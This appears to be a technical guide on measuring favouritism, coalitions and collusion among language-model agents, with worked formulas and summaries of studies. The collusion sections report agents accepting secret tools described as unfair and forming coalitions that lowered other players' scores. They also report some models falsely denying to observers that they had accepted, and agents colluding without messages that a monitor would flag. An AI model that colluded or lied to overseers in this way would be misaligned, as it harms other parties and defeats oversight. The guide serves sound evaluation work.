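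With 40 links, the two-cluster network did worst in all three games. The difference was large in the public goods game, but in the other two games the network in which every agent had the same number of links did almost as badly. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settles into free-riding and gets too little outside influence to recover. Studies of cooperation among people had suggested the opposite, that clusters protect cooperators from free-riders.

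The congestion results are poor with every network. The group would earn 128 in total if everyone stayed at home in every round, and 821 if exactly six agents went each time. Even the best result in the table is less than a quarter of the 821 the group could have earned, which a ranking of the networks alone would not show.

These results come from one small model, and the four arrangements differ in several ways at once. A tester could check whether the bottleneck between clusters causes the damage by moving links from inside the clusters to the bridge a few at a time, keeping the total at 40 and each agent's number of links unchanged.

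## Measuring favouritism in the network of who deals with whom

Agents in a marketplace or a large team often choose whom to trade with, pass work to or trust. If they favour their own group, other agents can lose business even though no single decision looks unfair. A tester can measure this favouritism by turning the log of the agents' dealings into a network and comparing the share of links between members of the same group with the share expected by chance.

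### From a log to a network

Each line of a log usually records who acted, towards whom, when and how. The agents become nodes and their dealings become links, but four choices can change the result:

- What counts as a link. It should be something the agents control. If software pairs agents at random, a network of who met whom can't show favouritism, while a network of who helped whom can.
- Direction. Members of one group may often approach the other group and get few approaches in return. A network without directions shows only that mixed links exist.
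- Weight. A link can carry the number of trades, their value or a trust score. It is simpler to draw a link only above some threshold, but if almost every pair passes the threshold, the network looks much the same whether or not agents have favourites.
- Time window. A network of the whole run mixes early behaviour with late behaviour. Short windows show change but contain fewer dealings, so chance affects them more.

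### Assortativity and modularity

Homophily is the tendency to link with similar others. The usual measure of the resulting pattern is assortativity, which is how much more often links join similar agents than random mixing would produce:

r = (e − x)/(1 − x)

Here e is the share of links that stay inside a group, and x is the share that random mixing predicts. The value of x is the sum, over all groups, of the share of links that start in the group times the share that end there. Suppose two equal groups make 100 trades, each group starts and receives half of them, and 70 stay inside a group. Random mixing predicts 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so r = (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.40. An r of 1 means that no trade crosses between groups, and a negative r means that more trades cross than random mixing predicts.

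The same 70 trades would indicate much less favouritism if one group accounted for 80 per cent of all trading. Random mixing would then put 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of trades between members of the same group, and r would be only 0.06.

Modularity measures the same excess without rescaling it:

Q = Σ [L/W − (k/2W)²]

The sum runs over the groups. W is the total weight of all links, L is the weight of the links inside a group, and k is the total weight attached to its members, which counts inside links twice. In the example, each group has L = 35 and k = 100, so Q = 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.20. With two equal groups, Q can't exceed 0.5, and dividing 0.20 by 0.5 gives the assortativity of 0.40 again.

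Modularity is more useful when there are no labels, because software can search for the grouping that gives the highest Q. Such a search finds a positive Q even in a random network, so the baseline for comparison should be the Q it finds in random networks, not zero.

### The shuffled-label test

Chance can also produce assortativity above or below zero. The shuffled-label test shows how much to expect:

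1. Calculate r for the real network.
2. Keep every link in place, but deal the group labels out again at random among the agents, keeping the group sizes the same.
3. Calculate r again, and repeat this many times.
4. Count how many shuffles give an r at least as high as the real one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one.

If 19 of 999 shuffles reach 0.40, for example, the p-value is 0.02.

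The test shuffles agents rather than trades because trades between the same two agents aren't independent. Suppose the 100 trades came from ten pairs that traded ten times each, and seven of those pairs shared a group, so 70 trades were within a group. If each trade independently had an even chance of being within a group, 70 or more would be within one about once in 25,000 times. But if each pair had an even chance of sharing a group, seven or more of the ten pairs would do so about 17 per cent of the time.

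Shuffling also corrects for the fact that agents can't trade with themselves, which makes the average r under random mixing slightly negative (about −0.05 with two groups of ten).

Small groups limit the test. There are only 35 ways to divide eight agents into two groups of four, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/35, or 2.9 per cent. With six agents it is 10 per cent, so a single run cannot reach the usual 5 per cent level and the tester has to combine several. A low p-value also doesn't explain why links follow labels. If one group joined the market earlier, for instance, that could account for the pattern, so the tester should shuffle labels only among agents that joined at about the same time.

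### What happens when agents can see group labels

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, May 2026) measured favouritism between two groups with the invented names Kappa and Tilon. (The four-seller pricing experiments by Lee are a different study.) Each run had ten agents per group and lasted 500 turns. In each turn, the software paired one agent with a random partner, and the agent chose whether to compliment, cooperate, propose an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, which started at 0.5. For example, a compliment raised each agent's trust in the other by 0.15.

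Lee tested six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in three conditions, with 20 runs of each combination. Agents could not see others' labels in the first condition and could see them in the second. The third kept the labels visible and limited each agent to two offers of cooperation or alliance per ten of its own turns. The trust gap in this table is average trust in the agent's own group minus average trust in the other:

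| Model | Trust gap: hidden | Trust gap: visible | Trust gap: scarcity | r: hidden | r: visible | r: scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 | −0.053 | 0.093 | 0.071 |
| Falcon | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 | −0.070 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Mistral | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 | −0.048 | −0.012 | −0.036 |
| Llama | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 | −0.048 | −0.021 | −0.044 |
| Gemma | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 | −0.049 | −0.006 | −0.008 |
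| OLMo | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 | −0.052 | −0.042 | −0.044 |

All six models showed favouritism when labels were visible, and it disappeared when the labels were hidden. The hidden condition is mainly a check on the measurement, because agents can't favour their own group if they can't tell who belongs to it. Even when the prompt showed only the agent's own label and its current partner's, the trust gap was 34 to 80 per cent as large as with labels throughout the prompt.

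The standardised effects (Cohen's d) range from 0.84 to 4.52, which is large by the usual benchmarks, but Lee warns against that comparison. Each effect is the average change divided by how much the change varied between matched runs, so a high value means the change was consistent, not necessarily big. The agents' actions give a better idea of its size. Llama agents complimented members of their own group 11.9 percentage points more often than outsiders, and Qwen3 agents stayed neutral towards outsiders 30.1 points more often.

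These differences don't show up in a simple count of actions, so an auditor has to look at who received each one. Making labels visible changed the overall frequency of each of Llama's actions by at most 0.6 points, and no model criticised or gossiped more.

Lee treats assortativity above zero as clustering above chance, and only Qwen3 and Falcon scored above zero. But the value expected by chance here is about −0.05, so the values for Gemma and Mistral also suggest some clustering. The way the network was built probably hides more of it. Two agents had a link if their average trust in each other was at least 0.6, and a single compliment raised a new pair's average to 0.65. Each pair met 2.6 times on average, and about 85 per cent of Llama's actions were compliments, so roughly nine in ten Llama pairs would have had a link regardless of their labels. Using the trust scores as weights would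 have preserved differences in trust between pairs.

The size of the trust gap also depends on the rules of the simulation. With an average of 2.6 meetings per pair and each compliment adding 0.15 to trust, Llama's 11.9-point difference should produce a gap of about 0.05, not far from the observed 0.033. The gap was still growing after 500 turns, so it would have been larger in a longer run.

Scarcity did not significantly increase favouritism in any model, and the trust gap fell considerably in several. In people, by contrast, competition for resources often sharpens hostility between groups. The scarcity here was mild, since compliments remained unlimited and agents did not compete for a common supply. The limit may not be what changed the agents' behaviour. Llama agents hardly ever cooperated or proposed alliances, yet their trust gap fell from 0.033 to 0.009, perhaps because the prompt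 now included a reminder of the remaining budget.

### When agents choose their partners

In *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2025) gave 50 agents a random location, hobby and favourite colour, then let each choose up to five others to link with. Assortativity, the tendency to link with similar agents, was positive for every trait and model, and colour mattered about as much as hobby. Even a meaningless lucky number had a small effect. Modularity was also significantly above zero, but this is weak evidence of favouritism because software had searched for the grouping with the highest score, and a random network of this size typically scores around 0.25 after such a search.

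Similarity is hard to separate from popularity and shared contacts, because an agent that links to a friend of a friend will often link to someone similar. An earlier version of the paper, *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), describes how the researchers estimated each effect using real networks of students, phone users and company staff. They removed one of a person's contacts, then asked a model to pick from a list containing that contact and several strangers. They assumed that

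chance of choosing a candidate ∝ d^α × w^β × c^γ

where d is the candidate's number of contacts, w its similarity to the chooser and c the number of contacts they share. For Llama 3 70B choosing among Caltech students, β was 2.43 and α was 0.28. Doubling a candidate's similarity score therefore made it about 5.4 times as likely to be chosen relative to the others, while doubling its popularity score made it only 1.2 times as likely.

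In the company network, β was negative for all five models, ranging from −0.36 to −2.44. Everyone in the network was either a manager or a subordinate, and the researchers suggest that subordinates sought out managers to advance their careers. So the same model can favour similar people in one setting and dissimilar people in another, and a test with friendship prompts may not predict how agents choose business partners.

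Papachristou and Yuan also surveyed people and report that people's choices agreed strongly with the models'. The survey is better evidence that the models choose like people than the fitted weights are, because the weights describe only the models. To compare weights too, a tester would need people to choose from the same lists as the models.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, grew networks of 350 agents by adding one at a time. Each newcomer saw how many connections 50 random members had, along with one trait of each, and chose three to connect to. When the trait was hidden, assortativity, the tendency to link to others with the same trait, was close to zero for all four models. When newcomers saw political orientation, it was 0.94 to 0.98, meaning 97 to 99 per cent of links joined two liberals or two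 conservatives. When they saw gender, it ranged from 0.01 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.85 for GPT-4o Mini. These traits would probably affect agents' choices less in a real task, because here the agents had almost no other information.

The gender networks also show why the direction of links matters. On average, about 45 per cent of links went from women to women and 25 per cent from men to men, so 70 per cent stayed within a gender, as in the trading example. But assuming men and women joined in equal numbers, men sent about half their links to women, while women sent only about a tenth of theirs to men. In the six networks where Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared numbers of connections, women averaged 7.4 and men 4.5, an inequality that assortativity alone would not show.

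### Preference, opportunity and imitation

Links between similar agents can arise because agents prefer others like themselves, because similar agents meet more often, or because neighbours become alike by imitating each other.

Suppose agents form two equal groups, 80 per cent of meetings are between members of the same group, and half of all meetings lead to a trade whoever takes part. Then 80 per cent of trades stay inside a group and assortativity is 0.60, even though no agent has a preference. A tester can tell this apart from favouritism by logging meetings and refused offers as well as completed trades, then comparing how often each kind of meeting leads to a trade. Lee's simulation avoids the problem by using random partners, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's does so by using random lists of members.

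When a trait can change, agents may resemble their partners because they imitated them. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, let 1,000 agents choose whom to talk to about politics and revise their opinions afterwards. The share of conversations within the left-leaning or right-leaning camp rose by 157 to 383 per cent, ending between 48.5 and 88.3 per cent. Gu, Luo and colleagues also have models update opinions and rewire links within the same simulation. It is then impossible to tell from the final network alone whether agents moved towards like-minded partners or adopted their partners' views.

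The benchmark for this rise also changes as agents take sides. At the start, 40 per cent of agents were neutral, so with two equal camps, random mixing would put 18 per cent of conversations inside a camp. If every agent has taken a side and the camps are still equal, random mixing would put 50 per cent there. The lowest final figure could therefore occur with little or no preference for like-minded partners. The highest is hard to explain without such a preference unless one camp had nearly all the agents.

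A tester can separate the two processes by running the simulation once with only links allowed to change and once with only opinions allowed to change. The processes may also strengthen each other, because agents imitate some peers more than others. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents accepted the same wrong answer more often from a peer with a similar persona than from a dissimilar one. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers hid the personas. Of three remedies, instructing agents to judge arguments only on their logic reduced it most.

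### Does favouritism survive when giving has a cost?

When labels are arbitrary and never change, agents can't copy each other's labels, but they can still copy how members of their group treat each other. An October 2026 experiment in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) separates this copying from a preference for the label and from unequal opportunity. Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one outsider, so both groups always had the same opportunity. Each agent then made a series of single decisions, with or without labels and with or without a record of the earlier rounds.

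The agent had to give away all ten points in one version of these decisions and could keep some in the other. The table covers seven of the 18 models and shows points given to the insider minus points given to the outsider. The fourth column shows how much the record added to the label's effect. In the last three columns, agents could keep points and saw a record that Chen had written.

| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving is costly | Added by real record, giving is costly | Record: groups favour themselves | Record: everyone splits equally | Record: own group favours the other |
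|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

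Favouritism persisted when giving had a cost, but its main source shifted from the label to the record of earlier rounds. Among the 12 OpenAI models that reacted clearly to the label, the median effect of the label alone fell from about 6 points to about 2. The record added 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

The fall in the gap from 6 to 2 overstates the change in favouritism, because agents that keep points have fewer left to divide. When an agent gives away all ten points, a gap of 6 gives the insider 80 per cent of them. In one of Chen's checks, agents kept about four points and the gap was 2.6, so the insider still got about 72 per cent of what they gave. Agents also gave away more after seeing a record, which makes the effect of history on the gap larger. Reporting the insider's share alongside the gap would separate favouritism from generosity.

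In the experiment, an agent also loses the same number of points whether it gives a point to an insider or to an outsider. A stricter test would deduct two points from the agent for every point it gives to an insider and one for every point it gives to an outsider. An agent that still chose the insider would be giving up extra points to do so.

The invented records are stronger evidence about the cause, because changes in generosity can't turn a positive gap into a negative one. When agents saw their own group favour the other group, all 18 models did the same. When they saw everyone split equally, the gap was at most 1.6 points. Chen concludes that these agents' favouritism is mostly conformity to behaviour they have observed.

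An individual's reputation could outweigh this. In another invented record, both groups favoured their own members, but the insider had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous. Eleven OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. Because agents recognise individuals, favouritism can also continue after an operator removes group labels from a running system. When Chen hid the labels but left the names, agents with a record still favoured insiders. When the two candidates also got new names, the gap fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

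In some models, the history effect depends on how the prompt is worded. Rewriting the task in plain prose reduced the effect from 3.8 points to −0.1 for GPT-4.1 mini. Chen therefore makes the strong claim about history only for the nine stronger OpenAI models, where the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings.

A test in which GPT-6 Astra meets only copies of itself would not reveal that it imitates favouritism. It split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, so the copies had no favouritism to imitate. But after reading a record in which others had favoured their own group, it favoured its own by 5.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way, while Opus 5.5 mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own group. A test of a model that will deal with other companies' agents should therefore include some runs in which a few scripted agents openly favour their own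 group.

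## Finding coalitions and judging whether they will last

Members of a coalition act for their joint advantage, which agents that favour their own group do not necessarily do. A tester who suspects a coalition needs to know who belongs to it and whether its members have a reason to stay. Game theory mostly studies the second question.

### Which groupings are stable

In a hedonic game, agents divide into coalitions, and each agent cares only about who is in its own. A partition puts every agent in exactly one coalition, which may contain only that agent. The partition is Nash-stable if no agent would gain by joining another coalition or forming one by itself while all the others stay where they are.

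Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, apply this idea to language-model agents. Each agent has a score from 0 to 1 for maths, facts and logic. The value of a coalition with k members is

v = (best maths + best facts + best logic)/3 − 0.15 × k^1.3

The last term is the cost of coordination, and the members share the value equally. In their example, the three agents have these scores:

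| | Maths | Facts | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Agent 2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The best scores in a coalition of agents 1 and 2 are 0.68, 0.65 and 0.40, which average 0.577. Coordination costs 0.369, so the coalition is worth 0.21 and each member gets 0.10. The same calculation for every possible coalition gives:

| Coalition | Value | Each member gets |
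|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 alone | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The paper uses the example to show that a pair can be better than a group of three, but it doesn't compare either with working alone. Every agent in the example does best alone, so the only Nash-stable partition has no coalition of two or more.

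Some games have no stable partition. Suppose there is only one skill, on which a strong agent scores 1 and a weak agent scores 0.4. Alone they get 0.85 and 0.25, and together they get 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving.

### When agents misjudge their payoffs

Language models don't always recognise the better coalition, so Guo, Wu and Yiu assume that agents are only approximately rational. An agent reliably prefers the coalition that gives it more if the difference is greater than ε. When the difference is smaller, it may choose either. They estimate ε at 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3 70B. In the example, agent 1 would gain 0.19 by leaving agent 3. By these estimates, an agent running on GPT-4 would leave, but one running on Llama might stay.

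The paper proves that a Nash-stable partition exists if ε is less than half of δ, the smallest nonzero difference between an agent's payoffs in any two coalitions. The proof also assumes that a more capable member never makes a coalition worth less, and that any move that benefits the agent making it raises the total value of all coalitions. Each move then increases the total, which can take only finitely many values, so the moves must stop. The assumption about moves fails in the game with one strong and one weak agent, where the total falls from 1.10 to 0.63 when the weak agent joins.

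The guarantee doesn't cover the agents in the experiment. Guo, Wu and Yiu put δ at 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04, and they acknowledge that it isn't. Their published skill scores imply an even smaller δ. One GPT-4 agent would get 0.182 when paired with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 when paired with one of the Claude agents, a difference of 0.003.

They therefore also derive a lower bound from how consistently agents answer the same question. Agents repeated their answer 86 per cent of the time on about five close decisions and 98 per cent of the time on about ten easy ones. About 90 per cent of the episodes with consistent answers ended in a stable partition. The bound is 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 35 per cent. Since the 90 per cent comes from the same experiment, the bound is not an independent prediction.

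### Do the agents form stable coalitions?

The experiment used six agents, two from each of the three models. One agent at a time could change coalition until no agent chose to move or 30 rounds had passed. With a plain prompt, 41.8 per cent of 400 episodes ended in a partition that met the paper's definition of stable. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent. A prompt that also told them to compare skills, gaps and coordination costs raised it to 73.2 per cent. With that prompt, the rate was 82.3 per cent for four agents and 57.2 per cent for ten.

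These rates measure whether agents said they wanted to stay, regardless of whether staying gave them a higher payoff. According to the value formula, each of the six agents would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and less than 0.20 in any coalition, so the only Nash-stable outcome would be for all six to remain alone. But the episodes ended with 2.8 coalitions on average, so at most 36 per cent of them can have ended that way. Many of the "stable" coalitions therefore consisted of agents that would have gained by leaving, and agents that were better at calculating their payoffs might have left.

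Another reason for caution about the headline figure is that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the same rates of 73.2 and 58.4 per cent for a test suite with 4, 8 and 16 agents, whereas Guo, Wu and Yiu report 73.2 per cent specifically for six agents.

The model also leaves out much of what matters in a real coalition:

- Harm to outsiders. In a hedonic game, an agent's payoff doesn't depend on the other coalitions, but the profit of a price cartel depends on what sellers outside it charge.
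- Overlapping deals. In a partition, an agent can't cooperate with one agent on prices and with another on supplies.
- Joint departures. Two agents might gain by leaving together even if neither would gain by leaving alone. Game theorists call a partition core-stable if no such group exists.
- Failures of teamwork. The formula assumes that a coalition always uses its best member for each skill. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), pairs of different models did worse on most tasks than their better member did alone.

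For a real system, measuring payoffs is more informative than asking agents what they prefer. The tester can make one coalition member stop cooperating while the others continue, then compare its payoff with what it earned while cooperating.

### Finding coalitions in internal states

This stability test requires the tester to know who the coalition's members are. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (May 2026), Berg, Schneider and Bailey look for them in the agents' internal states, which are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output.

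First they record the internal states of all agents on many occasions. For each pair of agents they then estimate the mutual information, which is how much one agent's state reveals about the other's:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Suppose two agents each have a state that is "high" or "low", equally often. The mutual information between their states is 1 bit if the states always match and 0 if they are independent. Real internal states contain many numbers, so Berg and colleagues sort each number into one of eight ranges and average the mutual information over randomly chosen pairs of numbers, one from each agent.

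Next they draw a network of the agents, or graph, with the mutual information as the weight of each link. To find the weakest place to cut the graph, they use its Laplacian, a matrix with each agent's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative of each link's weight elsewhere. For example, let A and B form one pair and C and D another, with weights of 0.9 inside the pairs and 0.1 across them. Each agent's total is 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the Laplacian is:

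| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.9 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| D | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |

An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 and belongs to (1, 1, 1, 1), which doesn't separate the agents because its entries are all equal. The next is 0.4 and belongs to (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying the first row of the matrix by this vector gives 1.1 − 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is 0.4 times the vector's first entry. The vector's signs put A and B in one group and C and D in the other. The remaining eigenvalues are both 2. Berg and colleagues adjust the Laplacian for differences in the agents' total weights, which changes 0.4 to 0.36 here but leaves the signs the same.

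To find more than two groups, they split each side again. This method, like a search for the highest modularity, returns a split even if there are no real groups. They therefore also compare the average weight within groups to the average weight between groups. The ratio is 9 in the example, and a ratio near 1 means the split is probably meaningless.

### How well does the method work?

Berg and colleagues first tested it on 12 small neural networks that they rewarded for coordinating in three groups, each with two pairs. The first split separated one whole group from the other two in four of five runs, and further splits recovered all six pairs every time. When two agents changed groups during training, the split followed them. However, members of a group also received the same signal as part of their input, which could make their internal states similar even if they didn't influence each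 other.

As a control, the researchers trained 12 agents separately, each to copy one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4 per cent of the time, so a method based only on behaviour found three groups. The internal states gave a ratio of 1.01, correctly showing no coupling. But the researchers had given each agent its own random inputs for this measurement, and agents that never interact and see unrelated inputs are bound to have unrelated states. When all the agents saw the same inputs, the three false groups reappeared. This is a serious problem for market tests, because competing sellers normally see the same prices.

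The language-model test used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than several agents. Its prompts described four people, for example with Alice and Bob in one team and Carol and Dave in another. The researchers treated the model's internal states at the four names as the "agents". The split matched the described teams in all five sets of prompts, though the ratio was only 1.09. When a prompt's team labels conflicted with its account of who worked together, the split followed the labels.

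The test shows that the model represents coalitions described in a prompt, but not that the method can detect coalitions that language-model agents form spontaneously. Berg and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging groups that need closer study. Another approach is to train activation probes, which are classifiers applied to a model's internal states. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests these probes on honest groups that look collusive.

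### Offering agents a secret advantage

A tester can also give agents a chance to form a coalition and see whether they take it. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered one of four players either a private message channel or secret strategic hints. The player could refuse the tool or accept it and choose a partner, and both got it only if the partner agreed.

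The standard offer said that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment still accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but both often accepted when a neutral description left out the unfairness. Four newer models, tested separately, also accepted neutral offers more often. These are the acceptance rates for seven of the 16 models:

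| Model | Channel, called unfair | Hints, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

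Accepting a neutrally worded offer is weaker evidence that an agent is willing to harm others, but the test is still realistic because an attacker offering such a tool has no reason to call it unfair. Refusals also need a control, to check whether the agent is objecting to the unfairness. Qwen2.5 72B accepted tools that were openly available to everyone, which suggests that it was, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused those too.

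The agents may have seen the offer as part of the game, especially since the prompt said it came from the game's designer. Removing the mention of the designer made little difference for most models, although GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell to 52 per cent. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14 per cent of the time, but it still always accepted the channel.

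An agent that accepts a tool forms a coalition only if its chosen partner agrees. GPT-4.1 always accepted the unfair offers, but only 30 per cent of its attempts to share the channel succeeded, and only 3 per cent of its attempts to share the hints. It usually invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every invitation.

### What agents do with the advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz measured how only four small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, used the tools, so these results don't show how GPT-4.1 or the newer models would use them. They ran each condition three times in two games, Liar's Bar and Cleanup. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and may lie about them. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. Cleanup is a version of the apple-and-river game from the tests of shared resources, and players can freeze a neighbour for five steps.

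The table gives the average score per game before and after the partners received the tool:

| Game and tool | Partners before | Partners after | Others before | Others after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.3 | 31.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.9 | 21.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Cleanup, hints | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |

In Liar's Bar, the partners gained a lot. With the channel, the share of claims they challenged fell from 98 to 31 per cent, and 74 per cent of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. In runs without a tool, scores and challenge rates hardly changed. The results with the hints are weaker evidence that agents devise schemes themselves, because the hints told the partners not to challenge each other. The other players fell far behind the partners, but their scores did not drop. Zeng and Rudzicz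 count them as harmed because they scored less than in the runs without a tool, but they were already scoring less before the partners received one.

In Cleanup, the other players' scores fell sharply while the partners gained little or nothing, so the group's total fell by about half. The partners did not freeze players more often than before. They may have stopped freezing each other and frozen the other two more, but the published averages don't show whom they froze.

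This coalition could still be stable even though the partners did not gain from it, because stability depends on how much a partner would earn if it left now, not how much it earned before the coalition formed. An agent that left might become a target and end up with almost nothing, like the other two players. Zeng and Rudzicz did not test whether this would happen.

### What a tester can conclude from behavioural logs

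Many testers can't see a model's internal states and have only a log of actions and perhaps messages. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, show how to measure a suspected coalition from such a log when the task has known payoffs. They first calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own action. The coalition's advantage is

average regret of the others − average regret of the members

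If two members each have a regret of 0.1 and two other agents have regrets of 0.3 and 0.5, the advantage is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The advantage can be positive without collusion if the members have easier roles, so Nakamura and colleagues compare it with runs in which the agents have no private channel.

In tests of 19 models, two agents with ordinary cooperative instructions received a private channel. Their advantage rose for 11 models, which the paper describes as most models tending to collude. But if the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about one time in three. When the prompt told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 models. By chance, at least 15 would rise only about one time in a hundred. Even a real rise might come from the extra communication rather than its secrecy. A useful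 control would give two agents an extra channel that everyone can read.

Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model rate the messages for collusion. Its ratings rose clearly for 15 models with the instruction but for only two without it. Models whose ratings rose more did not tend to have larger increases in advantage. Some agents planned to collude but then acted normally, and others gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. A tester should therefore report evidence from actions and messages separately.

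Players' messages can help predict whether a deal will last. In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private before they move. Their method extracts possible agreements from the conversations, then scores each one by its value to both players and by how likely each player thinks the other is to keep it. Agreements that players kept tended to score higher than those they broke. Unlike a partition, which puts each player in exactly one group, this method lets a player have several agreements at once, but it assumes that the log contains all negotiations.

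A tester with only a log can establish that certain agents treated each other differently from the rest, that they gained from it, and that the pattern began when a communication channel opened. Any available messages may also show an explicit agreement. The tester can't determine from the log what the agents intended, and a lack of suspicious messages doesn't rule out a coalition, because the agents may have communicated elsewhere or coordinated without messages.

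Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents to examine. A tester who doesn't know must search among the agents, which produces false alarms. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and nine or ten of those would pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance. The tester can use some runs to find suspicious pairs and new runs to test only those.

Asking the agents is not a reliable substitute for records. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a secret tool. When an observer could see only the agent's public report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted, and GPT-5.5 denied accepting the channel 47 per cent of the time even when there was no penalty for admitting it. Claude Opus 5 never denied it. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting most of the fair tools, so a false denial doesn't show that an agent has colluded.

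## Telling coordination from similarity

Copies of one model tend to act alike even without contact, so a tester who wants to show coordination has to find more agreement than similarity alone would produce.

### How much similarity can explain

Eighteen of Anthropic's 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". That is the expected number if an agent working alone would choose that name 60 per cent of the time. In a writing workshop, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Agents in different runs can't influence each other, so the match must come from what they share, such as the model and the prompt.

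Separate runs therefore provide a simple baseline. If 18 of the 30 agents in a run share a name, 153 of the 435 possible pairs match, or 35 per cent. If 35 per cent of pairs drawn from different runs also match, the agents within the run agree no more than agents in separate runs do. If only 5 per cent match, something within the run raised the agreement, either contact between the agents or shared circumstances.

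In another of Anthropic's examples, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their total reward. This case is harder to interpret because the agents could send messages. They may have influenced each other, or each may have reached the same conclusion independently. Running the game again without messages would help show which happened.

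Correlated choices are risky even if nobody coordinates. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10 per cent chance of making a bad bet. On average three of them make it, whether or not their choices are related. If they choose independently, at least half of them make the bet about once in 28 million times, but if they always choose alike, all 30 make it one time in ten. Testing a single agent would give 10 per cent in both cases. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because their contexts will differ and they won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to vary much less than people would.

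### Redundancy and synergy

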